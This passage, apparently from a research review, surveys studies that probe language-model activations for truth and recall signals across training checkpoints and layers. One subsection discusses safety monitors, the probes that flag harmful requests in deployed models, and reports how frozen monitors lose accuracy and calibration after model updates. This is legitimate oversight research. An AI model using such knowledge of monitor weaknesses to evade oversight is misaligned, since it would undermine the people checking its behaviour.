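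Both results fit the hypothesis, and the intervention is evidence that the model uses the direction. But almost any account of language models predicts that false context leads to more false text. A model could pick up the pattern of answering wrongly from several wrong answers in its prompt, without having learned anything from clusters of false claims in its training data.

An appendix follows Pythia-6.9B through pretraining. The researchers placed a factual statement after true or false context at each checkpoint and measured how often the model ranked the correct token first, how much more uncertain it was after false context, and how well a probe could tell which kind of context it had processed. Some of the results were:

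| Training step | Correct token first | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The toy model's two phases are hard to find here. By step 3,000 the model recalls only a quarter of the facts, but the entropy gap has already reached about two fifths of its final size. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because training keeps introducing new facts, so a real model is still memorising some when it can already check others. The AUROC values are also noisy, as the untrained network's 0.383 shows. More important for the theory, they found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the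 signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore shows that next-word prediction can produce a truth direction, but large models probably produce one in a different way.

### Truth and the most frequent answer

In the toy world, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. False attributes are random, so no single one appears as often as the correct one. Real misconceptions differ because people repeat the same wrong claim. If the claim that people use ten per cent of their brains appears more often in the training text than the claim that they use the whole brain, the toy mechanism would store the myth as the expected attribute and treat the correct claim as the mismatch.

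Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much the form of the errors in training data affects a model's preference for correct solutions. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives half of the probability to the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0 per cent, measured against every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. Smaller models did not favour the correct solution. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the share was 48.8 per cent, so the model did not favour the correct solution.

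This evidence concerns outputs in mathematics, not truth directions, and the correct rule did slightly better than one false rule of a different design (55.6 per cent for the correct solution). Krestnikov hoped to show that models favour true statements because they are easier to compress, but his two experiments on that mechanism did not support it. The results still suggest that training can filter out scattered errors more easily than consistent ones, so it is risky to generalise from a toy setup whose false statements are all random.

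### Truthful personas

A network that tracks who is speaking could in principle do better on popular myths. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that web text comes from many sources, some much more reliable than others. No source is right about everything, but reliable sources may resemble one another, for instance in a formal style and in the facts they agree on. A network could group them into a truthful "persona", infer from a passage whether the writer belongs to it, and continue accordingly. It could then favour what reliable sources write even when the opposite claim is more common.

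For evidence from a real model, Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, which is fine-tuned to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA's misconception questions. A linear probe on the question alone predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65 per cent at the best layer. This is a recall signal rather than a truth signal. They think the probe detects the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

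They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers and tested it on unrelated questions. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human graders. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-answer sets did not produce a similar gain. The model can't have learned the test answers from the training questions, so something more general changed, though it may not have been a persona. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, as the researchers point out, and "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve by learning to disagree. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers transferred better to this set, lowering the share to 31 per cent.

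More controlled evidence comes from a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Each equation began with a token for the "agent" who wrote it, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others used the false one. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no group of agents was generally truthful. Probes predicted whether the model's next answer would be truthful better in the version with a truthful group. The model also reliably extended an agent's honesty or dishonesty to operators that agent had not used in training, but only in that version. Just before the answer, probes could decode both the true and the false result from the activations, which suggests that the model computed both and then selected the one that fit the agent.

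Both accounts need the truth of one statement to carry information about the truth of others, but they differ in how the network gets that information. Each account's toy world contains only the route it proposes. The arithmetic model receives a label for every source, while the four-token sequences have no sources. Neither experiment can therefore show which route matters more in a model trained on the web.

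Some earlier probing results help separate these explanations. Style cannot explain why probes distinguish "Paris is the capital of France" from "Paris is the capital of Italy", since both sentences are written the same way. For such sentences, the network must compare the claim with something it has stored. But the losses that Haller and colleagues measured after superficial changes to a statement suggest that the signal depends partly on resemblance to the training text. That fits the persona account, although a typo or an odd word order could also disrupt the lookup that a comparison depends on. Large models probably use both kinds of information.

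If they do, the balance between them may shift during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 a prompt of correctly labelled obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, then asked them to label surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that relies on what sounds true does well on the examples in the prompt and badly on the test. Performance on the test jumped back and forth between checkpoints, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A single further training step barely changed the behaviour, so the jumps are not just noise between updates. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which kind dominates. They measured only outputs, so the internal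 truth signal may not jump in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the error of truth probes on OLMo 3 falls as pretraining continues.

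## How readable truth and recall are at successive training checkpoints

Researchers can fit probes to a model's activations at saved checkpoints to find when in training the truth and recall signals become readable. The main study of the recall signal concludes that it appears early and soon levels off, while the most detailed study of the truth signal finds that it improves until late in pretraining and again afterwards. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the studies differ in test data, metric, number of labels and length of training.

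### The recall signal in Pythia-1.4B

Tamoyan and colleagues used 1,000 football players, 1,000 films, 1,000 cities and 1,000 songs, with four relations for each type. Each prompt stopped just before the answer, as in "The director of the movie Inception is". A linear probe used the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the model would recall the answer. The probe was trained on 70 per cent of the facts and tested on the rest. For Pythia-1.4B, the researchers repeated this at checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, from the untrained network to step 143,000.

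The probe did no better on the untrained network than a baseline that ignores the activations. As the network trained, accuracy on the facts used to train the probe rose quickly and levelled off early, while accuracy on held-out facts rose more slowly. The paper's conclusion that the signal "saturates quickly" fits the probe's training facts better than the held-out ones. The held-out facts are the fairer test because a probe can partly memorise the facts it trains on.

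The curve is hard to interpret because accuracy rises so little above the baseline. At the end of training, test accuracy was 0.831 and the baseline was 0.803, a gain of 0.028. The baseline is high because Pythia-1.4B has "forgotten" about 80 per cent of the labelled facts. Nearly all of the signal's growth therefore falls within a few points of accuracy, where slow growth and early saturation look much alike. The final AUROC of 0.842 shows that the probe ranks facts far better than the small gain suggests, but the curves across checkpoints plot accuracy.

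The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes. The gain is bigger at 12 billion parameters (0.120), mainly because the larger model recalls more of the facts, which lowers the baseline. AUROC is almost the same at both sizes. Tamoyan and colleagues nonetheless take the bigger gain as a sign that larger models develop more robust representations.

The lenient definition of "known" usually requires only that the answer be among the model's 500 most likely tokens, so a fact can count as known even if the model has stored nothing about its subject. For a film's release year, for example, a model that has learned only that a year comes next may already place most plausible years among the 500. In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, models learned such general patterns long before they could recall anything about individuals. Part of the early rise in Pythia may therefore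 come from a probe that detects which types of question have few plausible answers.

Tamoyan and colleagues also tested how well the probe for Gemma 2 2B copes with changes to the prompt that it had not trained on:

| Change to the prompt | Test accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.896 |
| Double quotation marks around the name | 0.797 | 0.877 |
| Unrelated sentence first | 0.791 | 0.871 |
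| Same fact asked as a question first | 0.756 | 0.856 |
| Facts about other entities first | 0.753 | 0.845 |
| Other facts about the same entity first | 0.650 | 0.771 |

Accuracy falls further than AUROC in every row, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from a cut-off that no longer fits rather than from a weaker signal. The last row is hard to interpret because including other facts about a film in the prompt may change whether the model can recall its director, and a label that was right for the bare prompt could then be wrong.

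### The truth signal in OLMo 3

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei used Wikidata5M, a large collection of Wikidata facts, to build a much harder test for truth probes. For each subject, they generated one true and one false statement that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". Every wrong answer is the right answer for some other subject. The statements cover 37 relations for which a subject almost always has a single correct answer.

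The test set uses relations absent from the training set, such as marriages and the original languages of films, so a probe can succeed only if it finds a signal that carries over between types of fact. Ravfogel and colleagues couldn't run such a test on the small networks they trained to explain how truth directions arise, because each network learned only one relation. Wu and Wei also dropped facts whose subject and answer share a word, and drew subjects from every level of fame. The wording still gives some clues to whether a statement is true. For given names, a classifier that reads only the text reaches an AUROC of 0.85, since "Angelo", for example, is an unlikely first name for someone called Genichi Kawakami.

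The researchers trained linear probes with a million labels on checkpoints of OLMo 3. The first stage of pretraining, on general text, is by far the longest. Probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, fell as follows:

| Point in training | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint measured (step 10,000 and step 15,000) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 (midtraining) | 0.105 | not measured |
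| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Much of the improvement came very early. An error of 0.286 means that, given a true and a false statement, the probe ranks the false one higher about 29 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. If the untrained network starts at 50, about three fifths of the 7B model's reduction in error during stage 1 came in the first 0.7 per cent of that stage. The error then roughly halved over the remaining 99 per cent.

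Midtraining then cut the error by 30 per cent, though it added less than 2 per cent to the text the model had already processed. This brought the 7B model level with the 32B model at the end of stage 1. The improvement may come from the midtraining text, which was selected partly for general knowledge, or from the learning rate, which developers usually lower at this point. The checkpoints aren't enough to separate the two effects.

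The error can fall because the model has stored more facts, or because it separates true from false more clearly for facts it had already stored. Many of the subjects are obscure, and no probe can detect that a statement is false if the model never learned the right answer. A comparison within the paper suggests that missing knowledge accounts for much of the remaining error. Wu and Wei limited a second dataset to facts that the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model judges correctly, and placed each claim in a conversation in which the assistant agrees with it. The fitted error on this dataset is about half that on the first dataset for a 7-billion-parameter model, and about a third for a 72-billion-parameter model. The conversational format may also contribute to the difference.

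The linear probe's simplicity does not seem to limit its performance. Replacing it with a small neural network at the same layer and token lowered AUROC by an average of 0.001 across 13 models. Any information the linear probe misses is either absent from that activation or stored in a form that the small network also misses.

Post-training lowered the error further, and nearly all of this gain was present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. The errors of the three post-trained versions of each OLMo model differed by at most 0.002. Post-training also lowered the error at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, to between 0.60 and 0.87 times that of the base model when probes had 100,000 labels. But the test may favour post-trained models. Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's message and read the activation at the last token of the chat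 format, just before the assistant's reply. A chat model has learned to prepare a reply at that token, but a base model may not have, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with the format.

### How model size and labels limit a reading

To separate the effects of model size and label count, Wu and Wei probed 20 base models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels. Their main results come from a larger probe that reads every layer at every token. With plenty of labels, its error falls as a power law in the number of parameters:

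$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is in billions. For Qwen2.5, $A$ is 0.147 and $\alpha$ is 0.216, so each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.86. The measured error falls from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. With $D$ labels, the error is

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor $E(N)$ that the probe has yet to close. It equals 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as the number of labels grows. For Qwen2.5, the constant $B$ is 3,427.

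The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters. Its floor is 0.147 × 7.62^(−0.216), or 0.095, and $\sqrt{N}$ is 2.76. With 1,000 labels, the fraction is 3,427/(3,427 + 2,760), or 0.55, and the predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.55, or about 0.32. With 10,000 labels, the fraction drops to 0.11 and the error to 0.14. Most of the error at 1,000 labels comes from the probe's small training set, but a researcher who saw an error more than three times the floor might conclude that the model represents truth poorly.

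The law underestimates how many labels the probe needs for this model. It predicts an error of 0.15 with about 7,900 labels, but the probe needed about 16,000. The fitted floor also implies that the error could fall to 0.10, but it did not, even with a million labels. Over all the Qwen2.5 measurements, the typical deviation is 0.03.

The form of the size law held in the other four families, but the constants varied widely. Doubling a model's size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. When the researchers fitted the law to the smaller models of a family, it predicted the next model's error to within a quarter of its value in 72 per cent of cases. Assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last one was that accurate in 49 per cent of cases. The law therefore helps, though neighbouring sizes are similar enough to make the task fairly easy.

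Larger models also need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needs about 8,200 to get halfway to its floor, and the largest needs about 240. The constants come from finished models. Wu and Wei suggest that another law might combine model size and training length, but they did not fit one.

### Why a signal can appear early and still improve to the end

Task difficulty has the largest influence on when a signal seems to appear. Bao and colleagues got a perfect AUROC on statements about which class an animal belongs to. On such a test, a checkpoint whose representation has improved further can't score any higher. An experiment on OLMo-2 1B shows how strongly the choice of test affects the date. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fitted probes to sentence pairs of four types at 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and recorded when accuracy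 first reached 0.70. He also measured how well a classifier that only counts words could separate each dataset:

| What distinguishes the two sentences | Step at which accuracy reaches 0.70 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Mild words whose moral sense depends on context | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 6,000 | 0.59 |

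The more a dataset's vocabulary reveals the answer, the earlier in training the probe succeeds. These sentences don't test factual knowledge, but the same caution applies to facts, because a result such as "truth becomes readable at step 3,000" depends on the statements tested as much as on the network. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs include obscure subjects and new relations, which leaves room for improvement throughout training.

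The metric also affects how large an improvement looks. AUROC can't exceed 1, so equal improvements in the model look smaller as the probe gets better. During OLMo's midtraining, AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.895, which looks like the end of a flattening curve. But the error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.151 to 0.105, which means the probe put 30 per cent fewer pairs in the wrong order. Plain accuracy hides even more of the improvement when the baseline is high, as in the Pythia experiment.

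The number of labels affects both the probe error and the difference in error between checkpoints. With 1,000 labels, post-training appears to lower the probe error on OLMo 3 7B from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16, a reduction of between a quarter and a third. With a million labels, the reduction is about 14 per cent. Much of the reduction at 1,000 labels therefore comes from the signal becoming easier to find, and a smaller part comes from an improvement in the best achievable probe.

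The two model families also finish training after very different amounts of data. Pythia's whole run covers about 300 billion tokens, which OLMo 3 7B passes after roughly 5 per cent of its first stage. A signal that levels off within Pythia's run can still improve a lot over several trillion tokens. Even within Pythia, the truth probe that Ravfogel and colleagues fitted to the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still improving at the last checkpoint.

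The best-supported account is that the readability of truth and recall rises steeply early in training, then improves more slowly over a long period. Easy tests detect only the early rise. The evidence is stronger for truth than for recall. Neither study measured both signals on the same checkpoints, and no one has yet repeated the recall measurements with AUROC and a stricter definition of "known".

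### Fragility, a measure for probes that have levelled off

Harder data are one remedy when probe accuracy stops changing. Reblitz-Richardson proposes another, measuring how much noise a probe can tolerate. His main data are 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", so the experiment concerns moral vocabulary, not facts. On OLMo-2 1B, average probe accuracy reached 0.94 by step 4,000 and was 0.95 at step 36,000.

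To find the fragility of a layer, the researcher trains a probe on clean activations, adds random noise to the test activations, and increases the noise until accuracy drops below 0.6. The critical noise is

$$\sigma^{*}_{\ell} = \min\{\sigma : \mathrm{Acc}(h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ takes a few fixed values from 0.1 to 100. A high $\sigma^{*}$ can mean that the two groups of sentences lie far apart, or that many directions in activation space carry the same distinction. Both properties can change while accuracy stays the same.

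Average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, after accuracy had levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson later found that this fall came mostly from smaller activations, not from the representation becoming more brittle. Noise of a given size disturbs small activations more than large ones, so if all activations in a layer shrink by half, the critical noise also halves, even though the separation is unchanged. When he rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size, critical noise was nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0, and most of the apparent difference between early and late layers disappeared.

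One comparison still showed a difference after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the model from the step-1,000 checkpoint: one on fables, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three. On the rescaled activations, the copy trained on repeated statements had a critical noise of 1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The confidence interval for its difference from the fable copy, 0.01 to 0.91, only just excludes zero. Measuring fragility can therefore reveal differences that accuracy misses, but it has not yet shown that a representation keeps changing after accuracy levels off. Applying the measure to factual statements would require only a different dataset.

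### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can track a signal through training by fitting a new probe to the activations at every checkpoint (a refitted probe) or by training one probe and applying it unchanged to other checkpoints (a frozen probe). Refitted probes measure how readable the signal is at each checkpoint. If training moves the truth direction without weakening the separation between true and false statements, only the frozen probe loses accuracy. A frozen probe from the final checkpoint would therefore show when the direction settled, which could be long after the information became readable. Wu and Wei fitted new probes to each OLMo checkpoint, so their curves describe readability.

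*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracks a version of OLMo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results, in this case on programming tasks. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting the probe therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The remaining loss could mean that the model encodes the information less clearly, or only that the information is harder to separate with a linear probe.

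Work on safety monitors, probes that check a deployed model for problems such as harmful requests, has found larger recoveries. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning usually preserves the distinction a monitor detects but changes the direction that represents it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that the median recovery in that study was 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), small rounds of fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUROC of frozen probes on Qwen2.5-3B by about 8 to 10 points. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, did not cause a comparable drop on its own.

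A model update can change a probe's calibration while barely affecting its ranking, so even a probe with a stable AUROC may need a new cut-off. In some of the updates examined in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, refitting typically changed AUROC by no more than 0.01, yet the old cut-off no longer produced the intended rate of false alarms. These probes detect harm, refusals or private data rather than factual truth, but a truth probe also relies on a fixed direction and a fixed cut-off.

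### Readable inside does not mean missing from the output

Probe accuracy can rise faster than the accuracy of a model's answers, but this gap does not by itself show that the last step of the network discards what the probe detects. Ravulapalli and Chadha studied the gap by testing binding within a prompt. Each prompt assigns tasks to several entities, adds distracting text and ends with a question about one entity's task. The assignments are random and new each time, so the experiment tests whether a model keeps track of information in the prompt, not whether it recalls stored facts.

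In one version of the experiment on Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 at the first checkpoint to 0.972 at the last, while the model's own accuracy reached only 0.610. On questions the final model got wrong, the probe was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing among the six tasks in the prompt.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample to the idea that such a gap proves a loss of information. Suppose that the correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the final activation $R$ equals $Z$. The model turns $R$ into two logits, the scores from which it picks an answer, and these are $(0,\ Z-2)$:

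| Correct answer | Activation | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the activation is right every time, even when the model is wrong. But a classifier that reads the logits is also right every time, because the second logit is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model fails only because it picks the highest logit. Qwen3-0.6B did much the same in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues. It answered YES to every question, but the margin between its two scores still ranked the conclusions well.

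The general relation is

$$I(Z;\hat Z) \le I(Z;S) \le I(Z;R)$$

where $S$ is the set of logits, $\hat Z$ is the model's answer and $I$ is the amount of information that each quantity carries about $Z$. The step from activation to logits and the step from logits to answer can each lose information but can't add any. Comparing a probe with the model's answers covers both steps at once. To find out whether the step from activation to logits loses anything, a researcher has to train a second classifier on the logits and compare it with the probe. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with raw output probabilities, so part of the hidden knowledge they measured could be present in the output scores in a form that only a trained classifier can read.

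Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the comparison for two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, using the activation just before the output. On the final model's errors, the classifier on the activation was right 14 per cent of the time and the one on the logits 18 per cent. These similar scores gave no sign that information had been lost, but both were close to the 17 per cent that guessing among the listed tasks would give, so they can't show whether the information was there. The classifiers had only 20 training examples per answer and were tested on a prompt format they hadn't trained on.

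When the model answered wrongly, its logits became more informative during pretraining. The correct task ranked second in 12 of 232 errors at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 at the final step. The typical gap between the winning logit and the correct one shrank from 2.9 to 1.6. Even at the final step, the correct task ranked third or lower in most errors.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether Pythia-1.4B can use the information a probe reads from its activations. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. At step 8,000 this slightly lowered the model's accuracy, from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent, but at the final step it raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent.

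At this size, the intervention's growing benefit probably comes mostly from the probe picking the right target more often. When the researchers pushed towards the probe's answer, the intervention repaired 56 errors at step 8,000 and 174 at the end of training. When they pushed towards the correct answer instead, it already repaired 239 of 298 errors at step 8,000, close to the 241 of 271 at the end, so later layers had not simply become more responsive. In Pythia-6.9B, however, pushing towards the correct answer became much more effective, going from 98 of 214 errors repaired to 159 of 182, so the later layers may have changed as well in that model.

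## How the separation of true from false changes from layer to layer

A truth signal develops with depth as well as with training. As a trained model processes a sentence, its activations change from layer to layer, so a probe fitted at layer 4 can pick up a different property from one fitted at layer 20, even if both score perfectly on the same test. Most studies report results from a single layer. Wu and Wei's best truth probes, for example, used activations from layers 64 to 80 per cent of the way up the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model, for nine tasks of increasing difficulty.

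### From single facts to counting and arithmetic

Each probe read the activation at the full stop of a statement. The researchers trained it on 70 per cent of a task's statements and tested it on the rest.

| Task | Example of a true statement | Where true and false separate |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Almost perfectly, early to middle layers |
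| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Almost perfectly, early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfectly, early to middle layers |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late, with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| Counting over six cities for two countries | 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: (six cities) | Late, with heavy overlap |
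| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late, with heavy overlap |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late, with heavy overlap |

A probe can't detect whether a claim is true until the model has looked up or computed the information the claim depends on. For a city's country, the model only has to look up a stored association, but for a sum it has to compute the result. At layer 12, true and false statements of simple facts were already almost perfectly separable, but the probe for one-operation sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

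Counting over two cities looks like an exception because the model can check the cities one at a time, as it can with "and". This shortcut fails for longer lists. AUROC dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth barely lowered it further. Counting is probably what makes these statements hard to separate, although the harder statements are also longer. If length were the main cause, each added city should have lowered AUROC noticeably.

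### Why early probes get negation backwards

The probe trained on plain city statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 on. When Poulis and colleagues applied it to negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it still separated true from false but scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly.

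The researchers conclude that early probes capture a surface feature, sentence polarity (whether a sentence contains a negation). Polarity alone can't explain the result, because none of the plain statements contains "not" and the probe still separates the true ones from the false ones. A better explanation is that the early activations carry information about whether the city and the country belong together. They do in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false, so a probe that detects the match gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. The match is more than a surface feature, because the network must have learned which names go together, but it isn't yet a judgement about whether the whole sentence is true.

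Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already described activations in a way that makes this precise. They approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent truth direction. It points the same way as long as statements are affirmative, but negation reverses it, so that it then runs from true to false. Ordinary least squares finds the two vectors that make the approximation as close as possible. For statements about Paris, the signs are:

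| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the sentence names the right country, so for these statements $t_P$ is effectively a direction for whether the city and country match.

The formula also predicts when a probe will fail on negation. The average difference between true and false statements is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. How well it separates negated statements depends on

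$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

The probe ranks true negated statements above false ones if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, ranks them backwards if $t_G$ is shorter, and doesn't separate them if the two are equally long.

Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains. This share grows with the direction's squared length. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.10. At layer 12, both explained about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. This roughly matches the reversed ranking in layers 4 to 10 and the recovery afterwards. The match is not exact because the researchers fitted logistic probes, whose directions also depend on how other features vary.

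### Two dimensions as a stage in processing

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because, on several datasets, the average activations for true and false statements were farthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. To count how many directions matter, they averaged the activations for true and for false statements on each of six topics, and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. With affirmative statements only, one direction explained about 60 per cent of the variation. When they added negated statements, it took two directions to explain more than 60 per cent, and these nearly coincided with $t_G$ and $t_P$. Adding statements with "and" and "or" produced no third direction of similar importance. They found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and called it universal.

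The two-dimensional picture is probably accurate for layer 12, but the results across layers suggest that it describes a stage at which the model has only partly combined the match between city and country with the "not". In the closely related Llama 3.1 model, the two directions explain equal shares of the variation at layer 12, so a study of that layer alone will find them similarly important. A study of layer 7 would have found mostly the match, and a study of a later layer would have found mostly truth. The falling share of $t_P$ shows that the match accounts for less of the variation in later activations, but they may still contain it.

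At a layer like this one, training on both kinds of statement helps. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built around $t_G$ reached 75.1 per cent accuracy on statements with "and" and "or", which were not in its training data, compared with 70.2 per cent for logistic regression trained on the same data. On new topics with familiar sentence forms, the two did about equally well (93.9 and 94.5 per cent). A further test could check whether the advantage disappears at a later layer, where $t_G$ dominates.

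### How the directions settle, and what an instruction changes

Truth directions from different layers also become more alike with depth. Poulis and colleagues compared the probes from every pair of layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the first four tasks, the directions changed sharply in the middle layers and resembled one another in later layers. The directions for longer lists and arithmetic converged less.

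Some of this convergence follows from the architecture. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations in neighbouring layers share most of their content, and a strong signal tends to stay in the stream once it enters. The weaker convergence on hard tasks may partly reflect noise, because a probe with 4,096 weights trained on only 700 examples will not find a weakly represented direction precisely.

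Transfer between tasks is better evidence that the later layers hold something general. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-operation sums separated true from false city statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. Sums and cities share no vocabulary, so this probe must be detecting something more abstract than matching names. Transfer to harder tasks was much worse. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on those lists reached 0.82.

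All of these probes used activations from statements presented without instructions. The researchers also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and recorded the activation at the colon. This changed the truth directions considerably. For simple, negated and joined facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, and at some layers the old probes failed badly on the new activations. Differently worded instructions gave similar directions.

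Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference, but leaving out the word "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements, even though the instruction was still there. Much of the change in direction therefore seems to come from reading the activation at a point where the model is about to reply. But putting a meaningless sentence before the statement and "Answer:" did not improve transfer between tasks, while most of the instructions to judge correctness did. With those instructions, probes trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly before, reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the city statements. In the two Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in probes trained on counting. No instruction made the simple-fact probes work on the harder counting tasks.

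A truth direction therefore belongs to a layer and a prompt format as well as to a model.

### The model's own answers

In the experiments described so far, someone other than the model wrote each statement, and the statement's label is the same for every model. For example, "Paris is in Italy" is false whichever model processes it. Detecting a model's own mistakes is a different task because the label depends on the model's answer. Researchers often call this task hallucination detection, but they also use that term for probes that judge answers supplied to the model.

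In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions from four standard sets and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They then trained small networks to predict the grades from the activations of one layer. One version uses only the question, so it detects a recall signal, while the other also uses the model's answer. On trivia questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.873 with the question alone and 0.940 with the answer included.

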